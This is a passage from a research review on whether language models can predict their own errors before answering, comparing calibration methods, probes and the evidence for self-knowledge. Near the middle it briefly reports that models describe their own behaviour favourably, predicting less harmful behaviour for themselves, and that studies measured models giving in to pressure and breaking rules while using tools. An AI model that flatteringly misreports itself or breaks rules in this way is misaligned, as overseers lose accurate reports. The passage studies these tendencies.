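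The same reasoning explains why Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts never fell below 25% on four-option medical questions, although its accuracy on many of them was far lower. As long as the options a model chooses more often are right at least as often as the others, its average accuracy at any level of consistency is at least 25%. To forecast less than 25%, the model would need some sign that its most frequent answer is probably wrong.

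This limits error recall. If flags depend only on consistency, then among questions with the same consistency,

P(flag | wrong) = P(flag | correct).

Error recall on these questions equals the false-alarm rate, just as it would with random flags. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, always giving its favourite option:

| | Wrong | Correct | Forecast of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 120 | 480 | 80% |
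| Low consistency | 240 | 160 | 40% |

With a cut-off at 50%, the forecaster flags the 400 questions with low consistency. Its overall error recall is 240 / 360 ≈ 67%, at a false-alarm rate of 160 / 640 = 25%, but its recall on the 120 confident errors is zero. Raising the cut-off above 80% would catch all of them, but it would also flag every other question, including the 480 that the model answered consistently and correctly.

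Error recall can fall as the model improves. If further training corrected 200 of the 240 low-consistency errors and none of the high-consistency ones, the model would make 160 errors instead of 360. A forecaster that flagged only low-consistency answers could then catch at most 40 of them, or 25%.

How much this matters depends on how many errors models make confidently. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to 100 trivia questions with three more sampled answers to each question. All three samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and in two of another's eight. These are too few errors to estimate the share of confident errors in general.

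The same study gives some evidence that models can recognise some confident errors. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 in one model and 0.937 in the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples. But three extra samples give only a coarse measure of consistency, and the models stated their confidence along with their answers, so it was not a pre-answer forecast.

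Yax and colleagues argue that some confident errors may be impossible to detect from inside a model. Models learn from text that contains mistakes, so a false belief may produce the same internal signals as a true one. The arithmetic results show that training can overcome this for familiar kinds of question, since forecasts there closely matched accuracy. The trained copies may have learned which sums the original model gets wrong. They may also have become better at arithmetic after about 108,000 training questions, in which case training the model to answer correctly would be more useful. The researchers didn't test whether the copies' arithmetic had improved.

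The study tested small models, with weights rounded to four bits, on multiple-choice questions that they answered without reasoning. The findings may not hold for a larger model that can work through a problem and notice a contradiction. The researchers also compared correlations and did not count flags, so they did not directly measure error recall on confident errors. Low recall on these errors follows from the derivation above and from the high forecasts they observed on such questions.

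### CALIBER: separate targets before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues trained reasoning models to give two estimates in each reply, one before reasoning and one after answering. Their method, CALIBER, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many replies and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The model attempts each mathematics problem 32 times, and each attempt earns

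reward = correctness + format + [1 − (forecast − success rate)²] + [1 − (later estimate − outcome)²].

Correctness and format each earn one point or none. The target for the forecast is the success rate, which is the share of the 32 attempts that were right. The target for the later estimate is the outcome of the particular attempt, 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 24 attempts were right, the forecast's target is 0.75 in all 32 replies, while the later estimate's target is 1 in the 24 correct replies and 0 in the other eight.

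Using the success rate makes the forecast easier to learn without changing the best possible forecast. If the researchers had compared each forecast p with the outcome of a single attempt, the average squared error would have been

(p − 0.75)² + 0.75 × 0.25.

This is also lowest at p = 0.75, so averaging over the attempts only removes random noise. But for the later estimate, the choice of target changes what the model learns, because a target of 0.75 on every attempt would teach it to ignore whether its reasoning had gone wrong.

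Training the forecast was still difficult. The algorithm compares attempts at the same problem, so if a model writes nearly the same forecast in all 32 replies, the rewards for those forecasts hardly differ and the model learns little from them. When the researchers trained everything at once, the forecasts narrowed to a few values. So they trained the forecast alone for the first 400 of 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model and for the first 100 steps in a 30-billion-parameter model.

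The main result is better calibration. On mathematics problems, the smaller model had a calibration error of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that gives only one estimate. Its AUROC was 0.806, slightly above the 0.793 of the best competing method. Both scores are for the estimate made after the answer, so they don't show how well the model foresaw its errors.

For the forecasts, Finlay and colleagues report only separate averages for right and wrong answers. The table weights these averages by each model's success rate to approximate its overall average forecast. The last two columns show how many points higher the average estimate was for right answers than for wrong ones.

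| Model and test | Success rate | Average forecast | Gap before reasoning | Gap after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78% | 75% | 16 | 29 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 59% | 13 | 27 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 52% | 2 | 6 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 37% | 6 | 13 |
| 30B, mathematics | 82% | 93% | 2 | 22 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 89% | 1 | 27 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 89% | 0.2 | 14 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 88% | 0.2 | 9 |

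The smaller model learned to give useful forecasts for mathematics, and this ability carried over to trivia. The larger model forecast, on average, about a 90% chance of answering correctly on every test, whether it answered 82% of the questions correctly or 5%. It expressed most of its useful doubt only after it had answered.

The table can't establish either model's error recall. Even a gap of two points could separate right from wrong answers well if the forecasts hardly varied within each group, and the study reports neither their spread nor their AUROC. The forecasts can miss errors. Before answering who was convicted in 2009 of murdering Lana Clarkson, the smaller model gave itself an 80% chance of being right. It then wrongly named the singer David Lee Roth and lowered its confidence to 20%.

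The researchers report an AUROC for a simpler method that trains only the forecast. The smaller model scored 0.681 on mathematics, which corresponds to an error recall of about 27% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, if the forecasts for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The larger model scored 0.508, barely better than guessing, but its calibration error was only 0.023 because it had in effect learned its average success rate. The simpler method is a version of the one by Li and colleagues without their separate rewards for each part of the reply, so their full method may do better.

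CALIBER slightly lowered accuracy on mathematics, by 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 points for the larger one, compared with training that rewarded correct answers but not calibration. The method also needs 32 attempts per training problem and answers that can be checked automatically. After training, a forecast takes only a few tokens, while the later estimate, which has been tested more thoroughly, requires the whole solution.

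### Future confidence distillation

Kale left the language model unchanged and trained probes to anticipate a later estimate. His method, future confidence distillation, has four steps:

1. Let the model answer questions, and record its activations both before and after each answer.
2. Train a "teacher" probe on the later activations to predict whether the answers are correct.
3. Train a "student" probe on the earlier activations to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.
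4. For new questions, use only the student, which needs no answer.

An ordinary pre-answer probe learns from labels of 0 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones. If the model gets a question wrong but the teacher gives that answer a 35% chance of being correct, the student learns from 0.35 instead of 0. These graded targets can make learning easier, but they don't add information to the activations from before the answer. With a perfect teacher, the student and an ordinary probe would have the same ideal forecast.

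The student can also learn its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher gives a confident error a 90% chance of being correct, the student learns to forecast success on that question, whereas an ordinary probe trained on the label would learn to forecast failure. Distillation could therefore lower recall on confident errors, though Kale didn't measure this.

He tested the method on five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC and, in brackets, the error recall it implies at a 10% false-alarm rate. The recall figures are again calculations that assume bell curves.

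| Questions | Ordinary pre-answer probe | Student | Teacher, after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 (29%) | 0.731 (34%) | 0.756 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 0.628 (21%) | 0.696 (29%) | 0.722 (33%) |
| Mathematics | 0.634 (21%) | 0.652 (23%) | 0.668 (25%) |

Distillation improved discrimination in all three areas, most in logical reasoning. The implied gain in error recall is about 8 points for logical reasoning, 5 for factual questions and 2 for mathematics. The student still misses at least two-thirds of errors at this false-alarm rate, and even a perfect copy of the teacher would miss more than 60%.

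Calibration also improved but remained poor. In a comparison of probe designs, the average calibration error fell from 0.156 to 0.121 on factual questions, from 0.231 to 0.183 on logic and from 0.275 to 0.250 on mathematics. Right and wrong answers each made up at most 65% of Kale's questions, so a constant forecast of 50% would have a calibration error of at most 0.15. The student's error was higher than that on logic and mathematics, though it still ranked questions better.

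The student was less reliable on unfamiliar questions. When Kale trained probes on 500 questions and tested them on another dataset from the same area, the average calibration error was 0.27 for the student and 0.31 for an ordinary probe. When the test dataset came from a different area, such as mathematics after training on factual recall, distillation did not consistently improve calibration. Kale reports only calibration for the tests on other datasets, so these results don't show how much error recall carries over.

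The student appears to need few training examples. With 25, its average calibration error was 0.26, compared with 0.30 for an ordinary probe trained on the same number. But Kale had trained the teacher on the full training set, so the student benefited indirectly from many more marked answers.

In use, an estimate made after the answer costs 2.2 to 2.5 times as much as the student's forecast, mainly because the model has to produce the answer first. A forecast saves the operator that expense only when it leads the system to skip the answer or pass the question to another model. Otherwise, the operator pays for the answer anyway, and that is most of the cost of the later estimate.

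## Do models know themselves, or only which questions are hard?

A forecaster can catch many of a model's errors without knowing anything about that model. Suppose most language models fail on 300 of the 1,000 questions in the running example, and the invented model makes 140 of its 200 errors on those 300. Flagging all 300 would give an error recall of 140 / 200 = 70%, at a false-alarm rate of 160 / 800 = 20%. The same flags would work about as well for many other models.

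If the model produced this list itself, its forecasts would look like self-knowledge. To test whether a model has self-knowledge, a researcher can give another predictor the same information, such as the same questions and the same number of the model's past results, and check whether the model still predicts its own errors better. Moran and Whiting test for an ability they call individuated metacognition. A model has it if it can judge its own ability to answer each question, without attempting an answer, better than a signal shared with other models would explain.

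The comparison has to run in both directions, because one model may be a better forecaster in general and another may be easier to forecast. Let two models, A and B, forecast themselves and each other, and write S(A→B) for A's score when it forecasts B's success. Then

self-advantage = ½ [S(A→A) + S(B→B) − S(A→B) − S(B→A)].

A's general skill and the ease of forecasting B are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel out. A positive result means the models forecast themselves better than they forecast each other.

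### One scale of difficulty, many cut-offs

Moran and Whiting collected yes-or-no forecasts from 20 models by seven developers, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their six benchmarks had between 421 and 1,000 questions each:

- SQuAD, factual questions from which they removed the accompanying Wikipedia passage
- MMLU-Pro, academic questions without the answer options
- LegalBench, questions about whether a contract contains a certain clause
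- MATH and Omni-MATH, two sets of competition mathematics
- SciCode, scientific programming

They first asked whether the models rate the same questions as hard. Raw agreement can't show this, because models differ in how readily they answer yes. If A answers yes to eight of ten questions and B to only three, they must disagree on at least five. When B's three are all among A's eight, a single ranking of the questions with two different cut-offs explains every reply. But if B answers yes to a question that A answers no to, the two models must rank the questions differently. Tetrachoric correlation allows for different cut-offs by assuming that a model answers yes when a hidden, normally distributed level of confidence passes its cut-off, and it estimates how strongly the two models' hidden levels correlate.

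The researchers calculated from these correlations that a single shared scale could account for 55% of the variation on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro, far more than when they shuffled each model's replies. On LegalBench, two scales accounted for similar shares (36% and 31%). On mathematics and programming, the first scale accounted for 25% to 37%, but the assumption that confidence is normally distributed did not hold there, and the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

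Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, an earlier account of the project, describes an attempt to reproduce the models' forecasts on SQuAD with one small model, Mistral-7B. The researchers took the difference between Mistral's average activations when it said yes and when it said no, then added varying amounts of this difference while it made new forecasts. For each of 19 other models, they looked for the amount that best reproduced that model's replies. They reached roughly 80% agreement, and the amount needed closely followed each model's cut-off (R² = 0.78).

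This is weaker support for a shared scale than it seems. If two models each answer yes to 90% of questions, chosen independently, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. A stronger push also produces more yes answers, so the strength needed would follow the cut-off even if Mistral ranked the questions quite differently.

The models' cut-offs had little to do with their ability. On SQuAD, their average confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. A model that predicted success unusually often on one benchmark tended to do so on others, and Google's Gemini models were the most overconfident. The study's F-beta scores don't show which models are best at catching errors, because they were calculated with success as the positive case.

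The models' answers also had much in common, with one scale accounting for about 68% of the variation in which models answered which SQuAD questions correctly. Models that fail on the same questions should predict failure on the same questions, so a shared scale in their forecasts is not in itself a fault. The more important question is whether the forecasts contain anything beyond what they share.

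### When one model is more confident than another

Moran and Whiting's measure of this is pairwise calibration, which asks whether a difference in confidence between two models goes with a difference in success. Here is an invented example with six questions:

| Question | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's answer | B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Success | Success | Right | Right |
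| 3 and 4 | Failure | Failure | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | Success | Failure | Right | Wrong |
| 6 | Success | Failure | Wrong | Right |

Taken separately, both models forecast well. A flags two of its three errors with no false alarms, and B flags all three of its errors with one false alarm. But the two models get the same results on the first four questions, so pairwise calibration depends only on questions 5 and 6. A is more confident than B on both, but it does better on question 5 and worse on question 6, so pairwise calibration is 0. It would be 1 if the two models' forecasts on question 6 were swapped.

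The researchers calculate this as a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, between the difference in forecasts and the difference in results. Covariance shows more clearly what it measures. With c for a model's forecasts and s for its successes,

cov(c_A − c_B, s_A − s_B) = cov(c_A, s_A) + cov(c_B, s_B) − cov(c_A, s_B) − cov(c_B, s_A).

This is the self-advantage formula, apart from the factor of ½. The first two terms measure how well each model forecasts its own performance, and the last two measure how well its forecasts fit the other model's performance.

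Average pairwise calibration was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. To see what it would have been without shared difficulty, the researchers shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each forecast with its own result. This removes the last two terms and leaves the first two unchanged. Shuffling gave much higher values on every benchmark except MATH, so most of what made the forecasts accurate applied equally well to other models.

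Even the small remainder need not be self-knowledge. Imagine that B forecasts failure on every question and then declines to answer any of them. B's forecasts and results never vary, so pairwise calibration simply measures how well A forecasts itself, and A may be relying on nothing but general difficulty. The more two models differ in accuracy, the more this can inflate the figure. When the researchers compared only models of similar accuracy, pairwise calibration fell to about zero on every benchmark except MATH. (Fewer pairs qualify for that comparison, so it could miss a weak effect.)

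They also tested whether the shared confidence scale matches how hard the questions actually are for models. They ranked each question once by how confident the models were and once by how well the models did, then correlated the two. They repeated this with only the disputed questions, on which between 10% and 90% of models forecast success and between 10% and 90% succeeded.

| Benchmark | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, disputed questions |
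|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MATH | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench | 0.04 | −0.03 |

The shared scale works mainly on questions that nearly every model gets right or nearly every model gets wrong. Moran and Whiting suggest that on disputed questions, which some models get right and others get wrong, it follows surface cues such as length and vocabulary. These cues also predicted delegation in Ackerman's game. Some of the drop in performance on disputed questions is a statistical effect, because removing the extremes of a range usually lowers a correlation. But a system that chooses between models most needs good forecasts on these questions.

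### The exception in mathematics

On MATH, pairwise calibration averaged 0.072, and it did not fall when the researchers compared models of similar accuracy. At first sight, some models could predict which problems they in particular would solve.

The researchers then separated models trained to reason at length from the rest. Almost all of the effect came from pairs with one model of each kind, where the median was 0.129. In pairs of two reasoning models or two other models, the effect was not statistically significant. The researchers also read the explanations that came with the forecasts and found that the reasoning models had often solved the problem before saying whether they could.

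A model that has just worked out a solution has private information about its own success, but by then its estimate is no longer a pre-answer forecast. Moran and Whiting had expected reasoning models to develop foresight, because it helps a model to know in advance which techniques it can carry out. They suspect that training discourages foresight by rewarding only correct answers.

### Forecasting another model's success

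Yes-or-no replies might miss knowledge that a model can't easily put into words, so training the model to forecast is a fairer test. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to forecast both their own success and each other's. The test questions came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. In the "answerless" version, the forecaster saw the question and the name of the model that would answer, but no answer. It learned from about 10,000 graded examples and was scored on about 3,500 new questions.

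| Forecaster | Model that answers | Forecasts that came true | AUROC | Implied error recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 39% |
| Llama | Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 34% |
| Qwen | Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 38% |
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 37% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes bell curves and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The researchers emphasise the share of forecasts that came true, but a forecaster that always predicted success would have done about as well on this measure, because Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%.

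AUROC is more informative, and it gives a self-advantage of

½ (0.763 + 0.747 − 0.732 − 0.753) ≈ 0.013,

or just over one point. The same calculation gives 0.9 points for a smaller pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and 0.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. All three are positive, but the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B forecasting itself is 0.719 in one set of results and 0.730 in another, so a difference of one point could easily be noise. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. The figures support "little" but can't rule out a small advantage.

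Other models' records, by contrast, helped. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models and compared it with copies each trained on a single model's results. Without seeing any answers, the copy trained on all eight forecast correctly about two percentage points more often. When one model fails a question, the others are more likely to fail it too, so each model's results help predict the others'.

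### Knowing what one will say

The best evidence that models can know something private about themselves comes from a different kind of forecast. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. The models had to make these predictions without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and tested both on new kinds of prompt.

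Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's replies correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own replies, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's. On average, each model predicted its own replies about 15 points more accurately than the other model did. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama's replies stopped improving after about 10,000.

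In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training on questions about itself. Where its replies had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have kept matching the old behaviour.

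The advantage is 15 points here and about one point for correctness because a model can work out internally what it would answer without knowing whether that answer is right. For example, a model that would name Sydney as the capital of Australia can correctly say that the second letter of its answer is "y", but this doesn't help it judge whether Sydney is right. Binder and colleagues also note that a model has no direct access to the truth of its answer, which depends on the world outside it.

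They suggest that a model could still use the probabilities of its possible answers to state how confident it is. This would be a first-person signal, like the output consistency that Yax and colleagues' forecasters learned to follow, and it would miss confident errors for the same reason. The researchers summarize an early comparison by Kadavath and colleagues as mixed but generally positive evidence that models forecast their own knowledge better than they forecast another model's.

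The ability was also narrow. When asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the main character of a story, or the length of a reply, models did no better than guessing the most common outcome. The training also brought no clear gains on other tests of self-knowledge, except one that closely resembled the training tasks. Models could learn to predict whether they would abandon an answer when challenged, but other models could learn to predict this about them too. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Predicting one's own mistakes on a long task seems more like the tasks where models failed than like guessing a single letter.

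### How much is there to know?

A model can show a self-advantage only to the extent that its successes differ from those of other models. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) estimate this limit in *Strangers to Themselves*. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine sets of behaviours, including giving in to pressure, breaking rules while using tools, and answering exam questions correctly. For each set, they measured how often a model behaved a certain way under different conditions, such as different exam subjects, and asked the model to predict those rates.

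Let r_pool be the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and let c be the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share of variation particular to the model is then

1 − (r_pool / c)².

If the other models' average reaches 0.83 and noise allows at most 0.85, the share is about 5%. The researchers estimated it at about 4% for accuracy by exam subject and as high as 97% for tests of following company policy with tools.

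This weakens any conclusion from the exam questions. If models share the same strong and weak subjects, even perfect self-knowledge could hardly predict failures better than a good estimate of general difficulty. Self-knowledge has more room to improve predictions on single questions than on whole subjects, but the same objection applies, less strongly, to Xiao and colleagues' results.

The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rates, averaged over all nine sets and for exam accuracy alone.

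| Prediction | All nine sets | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About itself, from a general description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| About itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| About "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

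Averages over many models contain less noise than one model's prediction, so the last two rows have an advantage. A fairer comparison asks whose behaviour each model's predictions fit. They correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models. Self-knowledge was also lacking where there was plenty to know. On the two sets about following company policy, models that saw the opening of each task predicted their own behaviour with correlations of only 0.11 and 0.22. (The way such a task unfolds is hard to predict from its opening.)

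Asking a model about itself did change the level of its predictions. Models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, and higher scores on exam questions. Some of the overconfidence in their forecasts may therefore come from a habit of describing themselves favourably. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model on its own record changes the behaviour it is learning to predict, so its predictions partly describe the model as it was before training. Yax and colleagues' method avoids this problem because the original model still gives the answers.

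### Kinds of task instead of single questions

An operator may only need to know which kinds of work to keep away from a model. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked 27 open and six commercial models that read images as well as text to predict their accuracy on tasks such as counting objects, reading charts and judging depth. Each prompt described one kind of task, showed two examples, and asked how many of 100 new questions the model would get right.

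Of the 26 open models that followed the reply format, 23 overestimated themselves. On average they predicted 84% and scored 72%. Two recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, underestimated themselves by 12 and 18 points respectively. Language models therefore need not be overconfident, but low forecasts alone don't show that a model knows which questions it will get wrong.

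The open models were poor at predicting which kinds of task they would find harder. For pairs of task types, weighted by the difference in accuracy, their predictions identified the harder one 52% of the time. Ranking the tasks by other models' accuracy identified it 94% of the time. An accurate overall prediction can hide this problem. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an overall score of 86% and scored 87%, but it predicted its lowest score for finding small details in large images, where it scored 94%. Among the commercial models, only Claude Haiku 5.5 beat the ranking from other models, at 85% against 70%. When the researchers asked Haiku directly which of two tasks it would do better on, it was right only 49% of the time.

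These models predicted their own failures less well than a forecast based only on how hard each question is for models in general. The researchers also tested whether each model could predict its own particular weaknesses, by removing from both its predictions and its accuracy whatever other models' accuracy could explain. The remaining correlation between the two averaged 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.28.

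When a model was shown a short record of its earlier answers, marked right or wrong, its forecasts mostly repeated the share it had got right. This gave it a reasonable estimate of its overall accuracy, but an operator could get the same figure by counting the marks. Without the marks, the record helped little. Training also taught models their average accuracy, and this carried over to new kinds of task. But the trained models picked the harder of two new kinds of task in only 48% to 68% of cases, and models trained on another model's results did just as well.

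A private signal did appear once the models began to answer. Kim and Moon had each open model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it which answers were right, and averaged the probability it gave to its own answers. After the same correction for general difficulty, this average had a correlation of 0.26 with the model's accuracy, about twice that of the model's predictions. Other models' probabilities did not reveal the same weaknesses. The average is still a forecast for a new question of the same kind, because the model has not yet answered that question. An operator could learn something about a model's particular weaknesses from a few trial questions, without an answer key or asking the model to describe itself.

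### A baseline from outside

If a model's forecasts mainly reflect which questions are hard for everyone, an outside program might predict its failures just as well. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test for such programs, called assessors. An assessor learns from which questions a model got right, then estimates the model's chance of success on new ones. It may use the model's activations as the model reads the question, but never the model's answer. This rule saves the computation needed to produce answers that will probably be wrong, and it prevents a persuasive answer from swaying the assessor's estimate.

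PredictaBoard supplies the results of 41 models on 11,383 MMLU-Pro questions. For 38 of the models, it also includes results on 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard questions, to test whether an assessor still works on unfamiliar material. It scores the model and the assessor as a pair, because a model that always fails would be perfectly predictable but useless. The operator sets an acceptable error rate, and the score is the largest share of questions the model can answer while staying below it.

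The bell-curve model with a d′ of 1.12 gets 20% of its answers wrong. It can answer about 67% of the questions if errors are limited to 10% of the answers it gives, and only about 33% if the limit is 5%. The score combines error recall, false alarms and the base rate into one practical figure, but it doesn't show which of the three is responsible when a pair does badly.

An assessor that reads only the question is also the right baseline for claims of self-knowledge. If the assessor predicts a model's errors as well as the model does, the forecasts are no evidence that the model uses information about its internal state. The text-only predictor that beat most of the probes on trivia was such a baseline.

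### Are shared warnings worth having?

The evidence on correctness offers little support for the idea that models introspect. A model that predicts it will probably get a question wrong may only be recognising that the question is hard, which a well-read outsider could also do.

The source of the signal matters less to someone who only wants a warning. In their follow-up, Moran and Whiting asked one model per benchmark (two on SQuAD) for repeated forecasts. They compared how often each model said yes with the share of all their models that had said yes when asked once.

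| Benchmark and model | AUROC, model's own forecasts | AUROC, all models' forecasts | Implied error recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 20% → 37% |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 34% → 37% |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 21% → 36% |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 25% → 34% |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 17% → 24% |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 21% → 21% |
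| LegalBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 8% → 12% |

The recall figures are again calculated for a false-alarm rate of 10%. Adding the other models' estimates improved the forecast in six of the seven cases, sometimes by a lot. On SQuAD, it would have let an operator catch nearly twice as many of Claude 3 Haiku's errors. This suggests that models have limited self-knowledge, but also that other models can help warn of their errors. Even the best of these forecasts would still miss more than 60% of errors.

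The usefulness of such a warning depends on what the operator does with the flagged questions. In the invented example, the operator flags the 300 questions that most models find hard. If the operator sends them to another model that also gets 140 of them wrong, the total number of errors doesn't change. If they go to a person who answers 90% of them correctly, errors on those questions fall from 140 to 30, and the total falls from 200 to 90. Knowing which questions most models find hard is enough to decide when to involve a person or look something up, but not to choose between two similar models, because that choice depends on the differences that the forecasts fail to capture.

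Pareto AI is more pessimistic and calls such a signal a trap, because it passes tests on ordinary questions but fails on the unfamiliar ones where mistakes matter most. That may be true, but its experiment used only familiar factual questions. The argument also relies on models' average confidence being unrelated to their accuracy, which mostly reflects each model's cut-off, and an operator can change that. The fall in correlation on disputed questions is better evidence for the same worry.

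A model's own forecast still has one practical advantage over an outside assessor, because it doesn't require marked answers from that model. An assessor does, and those answers can go out of date when the developer changes the model. Xiao and colleagues' shared forecaster suggests that other models' marked answers could partly replace them. When trained on eight other models, it predicted Phi-3-mini's errors slightly better than a forecaster trained on Phi-3-mini itself, though they tested this only with forecasters that could see the answers.

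## How much more can be known once the answer is written?

A judgement of the finished answer is usually better than a forecast, as one would expect, since the judge can look for a slip in the reasoning or a name that doesn't fit. But the improvement is often small, and a model that reads its own answer can become more confident in a mistake.

### The same questions, before and after

Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for estimates before and after answering 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles. For the later estimate, he told them not to solve the problem again. Each cell in the table gives the result before the answer, then after it.

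| Model and questions | AUROC | Implied error recall | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.567 → 0.606 | 15% → 18% | 0.195 → 0.194 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.719 → 0.751 | 32% → 37% | 0.381 → 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.679 → 0.690 | 27% → 28% | 0.483 → 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.656 → 0.703 | 24% → 30% | 0.071 → 0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.500 → 0.791 | 10% → 45% | 0.188 → 0.108 |
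| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.767 → 0.695 | 40% → 29% | 0.341 → 0.472 |

The recall figures in this section are calculated from AUROC for a false-alarm rate of 10%, assuming the scores follow bell curves.

AUROC was higher after the answer was written in five of the six comparisons, but only Claude's gain in mathematics was clearly larger than the margin of error. Claude's mathematics forecasts were no better than guessing before it answered, but its estimates afterward would have caught nearly half its errors.

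On trivia, seeing the written answer improved the estimates little. The answer is only a few words long, and a model may already have retrieved it when it makes its forecast. Kale suggests that the pre-answer forecast, which takes less compute, may be enough for factual recall. That is too optimistic for GPT-5.4, whose estimates were weak both before and after answering.

On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's calibration improved greatly but its AUROC hardly changed, so it probably just became less confident about right and wrong answers alike. A fixed cut-off at 50% would flag more answers, but an operator who allows false alarms on 10% of correct answers would catch 28% of the errors instead of 27%.

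On the same puzzles, Claude's calibration error rose by well over the margin of error. Its AUROC also fell, but that could be chance. Kale suggests that writing out a long chain of reasoning can produce false certainty.

Two details of the set-up bias the comparison in opposite directions. Kale limited each reply to 450 tokens, which is short for a worked solution in mathematics or logic. When an answer is cut off, the model reviewing it has an easy sign of failure that no forecaster could have had, and Kale doesn't report how often this happened. On the other hand, the instruction not to solve the problem again rules out the most thorough way of checking an answer.

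Kale also had two annotators sort 200 wrong answers by cause. When the model had invented a fact or misused a theorem, its average confidence was 84% before answering and 76% afterwards. If confidence stayed near these averages, flagging only answers below 50% would miss most such errors at either stage. The figures are slightly circular, because the annotators counted an answer as invented only if it was stated confidently. The change in confidence after answering didn't distinguish between causes of error.

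### Questions the model has hardly read about

The pattern held when Kale translated the questions and prompts into Marathi, a language of western India. Calibration error changed by at most 0.051 at either stage.

Native speakers wrote 201 new questions about local events, such as which city a regional politician was touring in 2023. On these questions, GPT-5.4's calibration error fell from 0.421 before answering to 0.287 afterward, and its AUROC rose from 0.521 to 0.579. Claude's calibration error fell from 0.378 to 0.255, and its AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.616. Both models were therefore less overconfident after answering, but their implied error recall was still only 16% for GPT-5.4 and 19% for Claude.

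We would expect this if checking an answer takes knowledge that the model lacks. A model that never learned where the politician went can't tell from the answer "Pune" that the correct one is "Solapur". But Kale warns that the local questions differed from the translated ones in more than their subject.

### Reading both stages from the activations

A model's stated confidence may understate how much can be known from its finished answer. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of success from the model's activations instead. Its method, Companion Confidence Calibration, trains a small separate network on the right and wrong attempts Qwen3-8B made while learning to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. One version of the network reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, and another reads those of the whole answer.

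| Questions | AUROC | Implied error recall | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.785 → 0.884 | 43% → 66% | 0.124 → 0.103 |
| Factual questions | 0.650 → 0.725 | 23% → 33% | 0.268 → 0.104 |

The network was trained only on mathematics, so the second row also tests whether it works on unfamiliar material. Each AUROC is an average over five sets of questions, so the recall estimated from it is less precise than usual.

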